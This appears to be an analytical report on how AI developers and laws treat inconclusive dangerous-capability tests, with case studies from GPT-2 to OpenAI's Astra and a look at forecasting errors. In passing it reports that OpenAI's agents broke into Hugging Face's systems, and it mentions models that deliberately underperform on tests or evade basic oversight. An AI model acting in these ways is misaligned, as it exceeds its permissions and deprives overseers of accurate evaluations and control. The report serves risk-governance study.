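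A buffer also has to allow for noise in the test. The virology test has a standard error of 10 points, so a model whose true ability is exactly at the warning level of 32.2 has an even chance of scoring below it. To catch 95% of such models, the developer would have to lower the warning level by another 16.4 points, to 15.8. Earlier models had an average ability of 20, and about 65% of models like them would trigger a warning at that level. Unless the developer can improve the test, it must choose between late warnings and frequent false ones, so choosing the size of a buffer also means choosing a loss ratio.

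### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Each level has a lower alert threshold, and a model that reaches this threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. This version of the framework, 3.1, is dated April 17, 2026. Google DeepMind published the first version on May 17, 2024, version 2.0 on February 4, 2025, and version 3.0 on September 22, 2025, according to *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

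Google DeepMind's buffer has no fixed size, unlike Anthropic's original one. An alert can be based on test scores, expert opinion and other information. After an alert, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and then draw up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. The company may also test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress speeds up.

Google DeepMind can change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense when a test has proved too easy, but a company under pressure to launch could also use it to explain away an alarm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, considers the new version of the framework an improvement but criticises it for still relying on internal judgment with limited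 external accountability.

Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels, for significant risks that can arise below the critical levels. A model reaches one of these levels when it is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without further protections. The company then assesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, if it finds the risk unacceptable. An inconclusive result therefore has fairly mild consequences, which makes a false alarm easier to accept.

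The margin should depend on how hard outsiders will try to get dangerous help from the model. Google DeepMind's tests are deliberately conservative because outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than its testers do. The company makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than its own staff and can also look at how much its models have sped up its own work.

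The company uses base rates later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may consider how often people have attempted similar misuse and whether rival models offer the same capability with weaker protections. A history of few attempts can justify weaker safeguards without lowering the estimate of what the model can do. However, few attempts with weaker models may be poor evidence of how people would misuse a stronger one.

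### OpenAI's framework and its unfinished rewrite

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. These are scores suggesting that a model may have reached High or Critical.

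OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the results. It can find that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may decide without a deep dive. Its recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them.

The committee bases its finding on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and the passage on these decisions gives no default for cases where a deep dive is also inconclusive. Other passages are more cautious. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. For models that may deliberately do badly on tests, one option is to use a conservative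 upper bound on the results.

OpenAI also wants its tests to have high precision and high recall. The developer's virology test flags 60% of capable models (its recall), but only 11% of its positive results are correct (its precision). To reach 50% precision with the same recall, it could wrongly flag only about 1.2% of incapable models, down from 10%. OpenAI's aim is therefore much harder to meet than it sounds when a capability is rare, and the framework needs a clear default for what to do when results are weak.

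The framework is also vague about how much evidence its safeguards need. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new structure more sensible but says the passages on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI has used a cannot-rule-out rule for its most serious threshold. It applied the rule to the model Astra on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how further tests then led the company to conclude that Astra did meet the threshold.

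On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* explains that models were approaching or reaching the critical levels described in the framework, which mostly dates from 2023.

The rewrite may put more of the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Under such a requirement, a lack of alarming test results would not be enough for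 a developer to continue training.

In September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices. On November 18, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for research, internal use and public release, but the company does not appear to have published a finished replacement for the Preparedness Framework by early December. Version 2 of that framework therefore remains its latest complete statement of the thresholds.

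### How a cannot-rule-out rule works

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy contained a particularly clear cannot-rule-out rule. When a model needed a full assessment, Anthropic would treat it as having crossed the threshold unless staff could make the case that it was far enough below. That case required test results, evidence that the tests had adequately elicited the model's capabilities, and an informal forecast of how much the model might improve before the next assessment. Anthropic applied this rule when it strengthened the protections on Claude Opus 4.

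Anthropic's rule reverses the burden of proof, so not knowing whether a model was dangerous led to extra safeguards. Under a policy that requires proof of danger, a developer that knows nothing about a model can release it without them.

This leaves little room for base rates. Suppose the developer in the virology example hasn't tested its model and relies on the 2% prior. If "ruled out" meant a probability below 5%, the prior alone would be enough. But the prior would not have satisfied Anthropic's version 2, which required evidence about the model itself. Defenders of base rates can fairly object that a model may be very unlikely to have a capability even when no available test can rule it out. Those who favour tail-sensitive estimates can reply that a company choosing its own reference class could pick one that gives almost any model a low prior.

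The rule's main defect is that companies seldom define "rule out". If it means a probability below 5%, the implied loss ratio is 19. At 1% it is 99, and at 0.1% it is 999. After a clean result on the virology test, the probability is 0.9%, which would clear the model at a 1% threshold but not at 0.1%. Two careful teams could therefore make opposite decisions from the same evidence and policy. A company could fix this by publishing its threshold and its prior.

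The rule is useful even without a number because it is simple. Staff can apply it quickly when a launch is only weeks away, without first estimating how many people might attempt an attack or how much damage one would do.

A rule that requires safeguards unless tests can rule out danger is hard for a company under commercial pressure to argue its way out of. A weak test can't rule out danger, so a company that wants to avoid the safeguards has a reason to pay for a better one. If the policy required proof of danger instead, people who want to launch would benefit from weak tests, because those rarely prove anything. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the model, the test data and the money for more research.

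Responding to repeated alarms may also take fairly little work. OpenAI notes in its framework that many safeguards can carry over from one release to the next, so most releases may need few new ones. Reusing a filter for dangerous biology questions on another model takes much less work than building it did, though honest biologists still face refusals.

### The zone of ambiguity

The rule works best when at least some models can meet its test for safety. When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, 2026, it reported that this was no longer so for biological risk (Anthropic, 2026). Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing these tests wasn't strong evidence of high risk either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

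Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution.

A positive test result carries little information when almost every model produces one. Suppose the virology test is now so easy for new models that 99% of those with the real capability test positive, as do 95% of those without it. The likelihood ratio of a positive result falls from 6 to 1.04, so by Bayes' rule it raises a 10% prior only to 10.4%. A negative result would still be informative, but fewer than one model in 20 would produce it. When a company then announces that it cannot rule out the capability, outsiders learn almost nothing about how this model differs from the last.

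By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news item (Coulton, 2025). This assumption can be good preparation, but if applied to every new model, it doesn't help identify the more dangerous ones.

When a model crossed one of its thresholds, Anthropic intended to apply its own safeguards and to use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. In February 2026 it wrote that the persuasion had mostly not worked, partly because its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry, and partly because the political climate favoured competitiveness and growth. A company that says it could not show a model is safe is much less persuasive than one that says it found the model dangerous, even when it would take the same precautions in both cases.

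Within a company, a rule that always triggers safeguards can still produce the right decision. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and every plausible prior is above about 5%. Even a clean result on this easy test would leave the probability of a dangerous capability above the 1% threshold for adding safeguards, so the developer should add them to every model whatever the test shows. Since the test can't change that decision, the developer can spend the money on something else.

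The problem becomes serious when the next set of safeguards is much more expensive. Suppose safeguards would prevent expected harm worth 100 if the capability is present. A filter that costs 1 is then worthwhile if the probability that the capability is present exceeds 1%, and protections that cost 20 are worthwhile above 20%, so an 11% chance would justify only the filter. A higher capability threshold usually also involves greater possible harm, which lowers the required probability, so the developer has to redo the calculation for each threshold.

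The costs of protection are already rising. Anthropic introduced its current level of protection, ASL-3, in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. It warns that one company may be unable to provide the protections it had envisaged for higher levels, citing as an example a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". When OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, it estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored.

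Version 3 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Risk Reports every three to six months, which explain how a model's capabilities, the ways people might misuse it and its protections fit together, and assess the overall risk. The reports can therefore distinguish between two models that a cannot-rule-out rule would treat alike. Anthropic had already started writing similar reports on sabotage by its models, because it was becoming difficult and subjective to rule out that a model had reached the threshold for automated AI research.

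The new approach is less firm than the old rule. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but it describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments". An overall assessment of risk is also easier to slant than a yes-or-no finding, because small changes to several inputs can alter the conclusion even when each change looks reasonable.

Outside reviewers provide some protection against this. Version 3.0 requires external review of the reports in certain circumstances. Version 3.2, which took effect on April 29, 2026, also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, request an external review. Version 3.3 followed on May 26 and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

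A company could keep applying cheap, reusable safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, but require an explicit probability and loss ratio before applying expensive ones. It would still act quickly when a false alarm costs little, and outsiders could see which assumption the decision to use an expensive safeguard depends on and dispute it.

### What laws require

Governments have the same problem, with less access to the evidence. The International AI Safety Report, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called it the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Policymakers who act early on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared and, for some risks, make it too late to act. The report describes some frameworks that trigger protections when new evidence of risk appears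 and others that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers uncertainty more extensively than the other two main legal texts on frontier AI. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires companies to define in advance what level of risk they will accept, and to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable.

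When they make that decision, they must include a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, under-elicitation, and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. The margin should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. Base rates are useful here, since a company whose earlier estimates were often too low should leave a larger margin.

The code has companies apply the margin when they decide whether risk is acceptable, which lets testers report their estimates without adding caution of their own. It doesn't set the size of the margin, so two companies can comply while using very different loss ratios.

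California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, leaves far more decisions to the companies. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds, assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and choose safeguards. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't require a safety margin or set a default for inconclusive tests.

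The law requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives a company a legal reason to keep its commitments, whether it has promised to act when it cannot rule out danger or only when danger is proven. The law may also discourage companies from writing precise rules, because a regulator can more easily show that a company broke a numerical commitment than a promise to use holistic judgment.

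New York's RAISE Act nearly set a standard of its own. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. American courts often judge what is reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent, which is close to the loss-ratio rule. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with an agreement to amend it along the lines of California's law. The amended version relies on published frameworks and safety incident reports instead of a ban on unreasonable risk.

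Companies can also keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how its practices align with the California law and the EU code. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise has a separate compliance framework. A company may therefore be able to drop a cannot-rule-out rule without breaking the law if the rule appears only in a voluntary policy.

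## Alarms raised on weak evidence and what became of them

Developers have acted on inconclusive evidence several times since 2019, and later evidence sometimes shows whether they were right. Four public cases are OpenAI's GPT-2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's Astra.

### How to score an alarm

Later evidence can confirm an alarm by showing that the model had the suspected capability, or refute it by showing that the model did not. If it does neither, the alarm is unresolved. Which evidence counts depends on what the developer feared. For example, an alarm about what a model can do isn't refuted just because nobody has misused the model. A developer who says it cannot rule out a capability is describing its evidence, so the statement can be correct even if the model lacks the capability.

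Many alarms stay unresolved because developers respond to them. If safeguards work, they prevent the attacks that would have confirmed the alarm, and the outcome looks the same as if the model had been harmless. Even without safeguards, a year with no attack is weak evidence that a model is harmless when the feared harm is rare. Suppose a model with the dangerous capability has a one in 1,000 chance per year of leading to an attack, and a model without it has no chance. A year with no attack is then 99.9% as likely with the capability as without it, so it lowers an 11% probability of the capability to 10.99%.

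Developers release new models before studies of the old ones finish, and they have little reason to pay for more research on a model they have replaced. If the new model has the capability, that doesn't confirm the alarm about the old one, because the alarm may have been premature.

An alarm is usually easier to confirm than to refute, because one reproducible demonstration of the capability is enough, whereas failed attempts may only mean that testers did not elicit it well enough. True alarms are therefore more likely to be resolved than false ones.

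### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time, but published only the smallest version. That version had 124 million parameters, about 8% as many as the full model. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was worried about misuse, including automated deepfakes. In May the company adopted what it called a staged release, according to MIT Technology Review, and began publishing larger versions one at a time. The August version was half the size of the full model.

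OpenAI's alarm about GPT-2 rested mostly on extrapolation. Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful to people who wanted to deceive others. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In August 2019, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or misuse of the half-size version could still change its plan to release the full one.

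By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it had better evidence. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version and 6.07 for one about a quarter of the full size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", only some discussion of using the model for purposes such as spam and phishing.

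These results confirm that GPT-2 could write convincing text and that extremists could adapt it. They don't settle whether misuse would have been widespread, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of those nine months. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. This case looks most like a false alarm of the four. Even if the fear had been justified, spam and propaganda are less dangerous than a biological weapon.

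The main drawback of OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was that most outside researchers had to wait nine months for the full model. By the end, the delay offered little protection, because other developers had released larger language models since August 2019. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. The early caution is easier to defend, since OpenAI could not have taken the model back once it was published.

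### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic decided to strengthen its safeguards before it had finished testing Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the capability threshold for biological and other weapons that it did not need the ASL-3 safeguards. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some related tasks, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. It therefore chose to apply the safeguards to its next frontier model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary, so that it would be ready early and could begin finding faults in them.

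The test results, which Anthropic published in the model's system card in May 2025, were mixed.

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53 times the control group's score | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant added risk from 5 times |
| First long virology task | 0.83 | Capability ruled out below 0.5, ruled in above 0.8 |
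| Second long virology task | 0.72 | The same |
| Questions about biological weapons | Beat experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | No design both evaded screening and could be assembled | At least one complete success |

The measured uplift of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the capability. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days drafting a plan. The control group scored 25% ± 13% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. If the ± figures are standard deviations among about nine people per group, there is roughly a 29% chance that the true uplift was above 2.8. If they are standard errors, the chance is about 43%. These rough estimates use no prior, and one based on Sonnet 3.7's uplift of 1.53 would lower them. Either way, checking only whether 2.53 was below 2.8 would have missed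 a substantial chance that the true uplift was above the threshold.

Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and Anthropic regards written trials as much weaker evidence than real-world attempts. Ho and Berg questioned the upper threshold of five times the control score, which they calculated would be 125% for a control score of 25%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, no model could have reached that threshold in this trial, although Anthropic also set an alternative threshold based on raw uplift.

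Anthropic used judgment in applying its thresholds. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model it tested at the same time, scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two virology tasks, too high to rule out the capability on those tests alone. Anthropic still concluded from all the evidence that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 safeguards, because its uplift was only 1.70 and expert red-teamers were less worried about it. This may well have been the right decision, but it shows that "cannot rule out" depended on how Anthropic weighed the tests.

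Whether Opus 4 had the capability is still unresolved. At launch Anthropic said it would continue testing and might remove the safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold. The Active Site laboratory trial, in which Opus 4 was one of several models available, found no significant uplift but had too few successes to settle the question. In July 2026 Anthropic still said of a successor, Claude Opus 5, that it would "treat the model as having" the capability. This policy for handling Opus 5 doesn't establish what Opus 4 could do.

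Whether the precaution was right depends on what Anthropic knew in May 2025. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the true uplift in planning was above 2.8, and a 20% chance that a model with that much uplift in planning would also give dangerous help in practice. The chance that the model had the dangerous capability would then be 6%, which justifies safeguards if a miss is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it could not rule out this risk.

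It seems that a false alarm would have done fairly little harm. Anthropic's classifiers, AI systems that screen requests and answers, initially covered only biological weapons, and in tests before launch they added moderate computing costs. They would block some legitimate requests, but Anthropic expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic and allowed exemptions for vetted users. The security measures were more extensive, with over 100 controls to protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic expected to need all these measures for later models, so a false alarm would mostly have meant adopting them early. On these facts, the precaution was sound whether or not Opus 4 was dangerous.

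### ChatGPT agent and the argument from small steps

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The company treated it as having High capability in biology, meaning it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, although the company had no definitive evidence of this. OpenAI argued mainly that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of improvements could cross it even if each looked minor. For example, a model family 15 points below a threshold would reach it after five releases that each gained 3 points, but a tester who looked only for large jumps would never raise an alarm.

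In 2019, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 partly because its text was only slightly more credible than the half-size version's. Such a small increase is reassuring if the earlier model was clearly safe, but not if it was already close to dangerous.

The new tests provided little evidence of a jump in capability. On a set of virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. It got the highest score yet on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but fell below the median expert's 42%. Testers from SecureBio found it about as capable as OpenAI's earlier model o3 on most tasks, and better on those that required combining many sources.

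The clearest gain was on ten very hard biology questions, where the agent got 4 right and o3 had averaged 1.5. If the questions were equally difficult, a model with o3's success rate would get at least 4 right about 5% of the time. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. If it used the same runs to choose the questions and to calculate the average, o3's score was probably too low and the gain exaggerated.

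Another problem made the agent look weaker. In two other tests, it appeared to start answering after one short round of reasoning instead of a long series of searches and calculations, and its scores fell below o3's. The testers happened to notice this under-elicitation.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. The experts thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, such as graduate students. But they found mistakes that could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months, and said novices would still need practical skills.

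OpenAI responded by training the agent to refuse suspicious requests and having experts review those that its systems flagged. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that releasing the agent without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence. OpenAI did not report how many legitimate users the safeguards turned away, so it is hard to say how much harm a false alarm would have done.

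The alarm is unresolved. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same designation and again said it lacked definitive evidence. More than a year later, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI was still treating its newest model as High in biology as a precaution, and laboratory studies could yet change that conclusion. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four tests, but OpenAI thought two of those three might have become too easy to be informative.

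In one of those two cases, Astra answered 63% of its 60 questions correctly, below the 80% warning level. OpenAI counted the model's many refusals as correct answers to get a conservative upper bound, which raised the score to 90%. Leaving out the refused questions would give about 86%, also above the warning level. Still, a reader who took the 90% as a best estimate and then added a safety margin would be adding caution to a score that already includes it.

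OpenAI was more definite about GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a later model specialised for biology, reporting that its test results met the High threshold. That makes the 2025 alarm look early at worst, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT agent had the capability. The agent performed much like o3, so if it did have the capability, o3 may have had it too, in which case OpenAI had missed it in o3.

### Astra, from suspicion to finding

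On August 7, 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On September 1, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

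Standard benchmarks could not have settled the matter. OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect score on the ExploitBench hacking test came partly from its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different one that was already public. On a version of the test rebuilt from newer flaws, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unreported flaws.

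The most direct evidence came from expert-led laboratory tests on real software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. OpenAI's experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the model. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in an operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

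The browser test also shows why test conditions matter. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They asked it to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Without the repeat, a critic could reasonably have objected that the target was not well protected.

Some evidence was against the finding. The security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. These failures don't cancel OpenAI's verified successes, but those successes covered only two targets and the threshold refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI still had to use some judgment. Astra's later success on Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, also supports the finding.

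This alarm was easier to resolve than the biological ones because an attack on software either works or doesn't, and researchers can try it safely on their own computers. They can't ethically let a novice finish making a dangerous pathogen to test whether a model helps. This alarm also seems to have started from stronger evidence than the others, so its confirmation is less useful for judging alarms based on weak tests.

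OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and delayed parts of the model's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI released Astra publicly on September 3. It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the alarm, because OpenAI had also paused some training after an earlier incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

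The response to a true alarm can also burden users. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and warned that its monitoring could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. The limits also kept some businesses and government agencies from using the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

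Anthropic's caution over its April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a response to an ability that tests had demonstrated, so it does not count as an alarm raised on weak evidence. Mythos Preview had already completed a simulated network attack that no earlier public model had managed. In June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, and one of its product managers told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

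### What four cases can show about false alarms

| Case | Evidence at the time | Action and main cost | Later evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Coherent text, with misuse inferred | Nine-month delay of the full model | Convincing text and propaganda, but no strong evidence of misuse | Writing ability confirmed, widespread misuse unresolved |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Mixed test results near Anthropic's thresholds | ASL-3 safeguards, with moderate computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests | Inconclusive laboratory trial | Unresolved |
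| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Small gains over models already near the threshold | Refusals and expert review, at an unknown cost to honest users | Later models still treated as High | Unresolved |
| Astra, 2026 | Strong early results in hacking tests | Paused work, delayed release and limited access | Working attacks on real, well-protected software | Confirmed |

If the GPT-2 alarm is judged by the fear of widespread misuse, one of the four alarms is confirmed, none is refuted and three are unresolved, so the share that were false could be anywhere from zero to 75%. We can infer even less from these cases about alarms in general. The one resolved alarm was true, but at 95% confidence that is compatible with as many as 95% of alarms being false. Even if all four had been resolved and exactly one had been false, the 95% confidence interval for the false share would run from about 1% to 81%.

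The four cases are also a selected group, since all of them involve two companies and became well known because the developers announced them. A company that privately investigates a suspicion and finds nothing may never mention it, which would hide false alarms. The two biological alarms came within two months of each other and relied on similar tests, so if those tests exaggerate the danger, both alarms could be false for the same reason.

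Calculating the share of harmless models that trigger an alarm would require counting the harmless models that did not trigger one. Sonnet 4 might be one of these, but only if Anthropic was right to clear it.

A high share of false alarms would not prove that developers were too cautious, because a low threshold for adding safeguards produces many false alarms even when the estimates are accurate. Among 20 independent alarms, each with an 11% chance of being true, about two should turn out to be true. There would be about a 10% chance that none did, even if the 11% estimate were accurate, so that result would be only mild evidence of exaggeration. None of the four announcements gave a probability, so even a complete set of outcomes could not show whether the developers' estimates were accurate.

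## Dangerous capabilities that tests and forecasters underestimated

Besides raising false alarms, developers can conclude that a model lacks a capability it has. Some of these misses occur because forecasters expected slower progress. Others occur because tests fail to bring out what a model can do, or because assessors have good evidence but underestimate its significance.

### When models would match virologists

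The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. The institute asked when models would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, among other capabilities. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

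The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. An expert who held both views can have given a match by early 2026 at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Once o3 had matched the virologists, the same expert should have raised the estimate to 1.5%.

There is little sign that experts raised their estimates after o3's result. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) after August 2025 for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The respondents and the exact definition of the risk had changed, so this doesn't prove that anyone ignored o3's result. But the 1.5% was an estimate for a hypothetical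 case, and few experts may have stood by it once that case came true.

In the later survey, people instead overestimated how many novices with AI would finish the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial. The median virologist predicted 40% and the median superforecaster predicted 16%, but only 5.2% finished. All three groups also expected too much of the novices without AI, so part of the error came from underestimating how hard laboratory work is. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, and nine raised it.

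Forecasters therefore underestimated how well models would answer virology questions and overestimated how well novices would do in a laboratory with a model's help. These errors can offset each other. The developer's 10% prior in the virology example combined a 16% chance of a high score with a 50% chance that a high-scoring model has the real capability. If the right figures were 50% and 20%, the prior would be 11%. Correcting only the chance of a high score would have raised the prior to 26%, much further from 11% than the original 10%.

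### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

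The largest error was in mathematics. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very fast progress and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%.

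| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the best virology team | After 2030 | April 2025 | Too slow |
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd's forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 | Too slow |
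| Progress as a share of the AI 2027 scenario's pace | 100% | About 75% | Too fast |
| Novices with AI finishing core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |

Todd attributes part of his error to what amounts to shrinkage. In early 2025, it was unclear whether progress would continue at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the older rate, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. Progress continued at the faster rate.

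The same choice can arise in the virology example, where the last model scored 30, the threshold is 40 and forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5. If scores keep rising by the older 5 points per generation, the next model has a 16% chance of reaching the threshold. If they rise by a more recent 10 points, it has a 50% chance. A developer who thinks the two trends equally likely should estimate 33%. That is reasonable, although it will look too low afterwards if the faster trend holds. It is also high enough to justify safeguards at a loss ratio of 100, so averaging the two probabilities need not lead to a bad decision.

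Todd also made an error unrelated to base rates, which was to underestimate how quickly low scores can grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. If two successive models score 2% and 4%, adding two points each time gives 6%, 8% and 10% for the next three, while doubling each time gives 8%, 16% and 32%.

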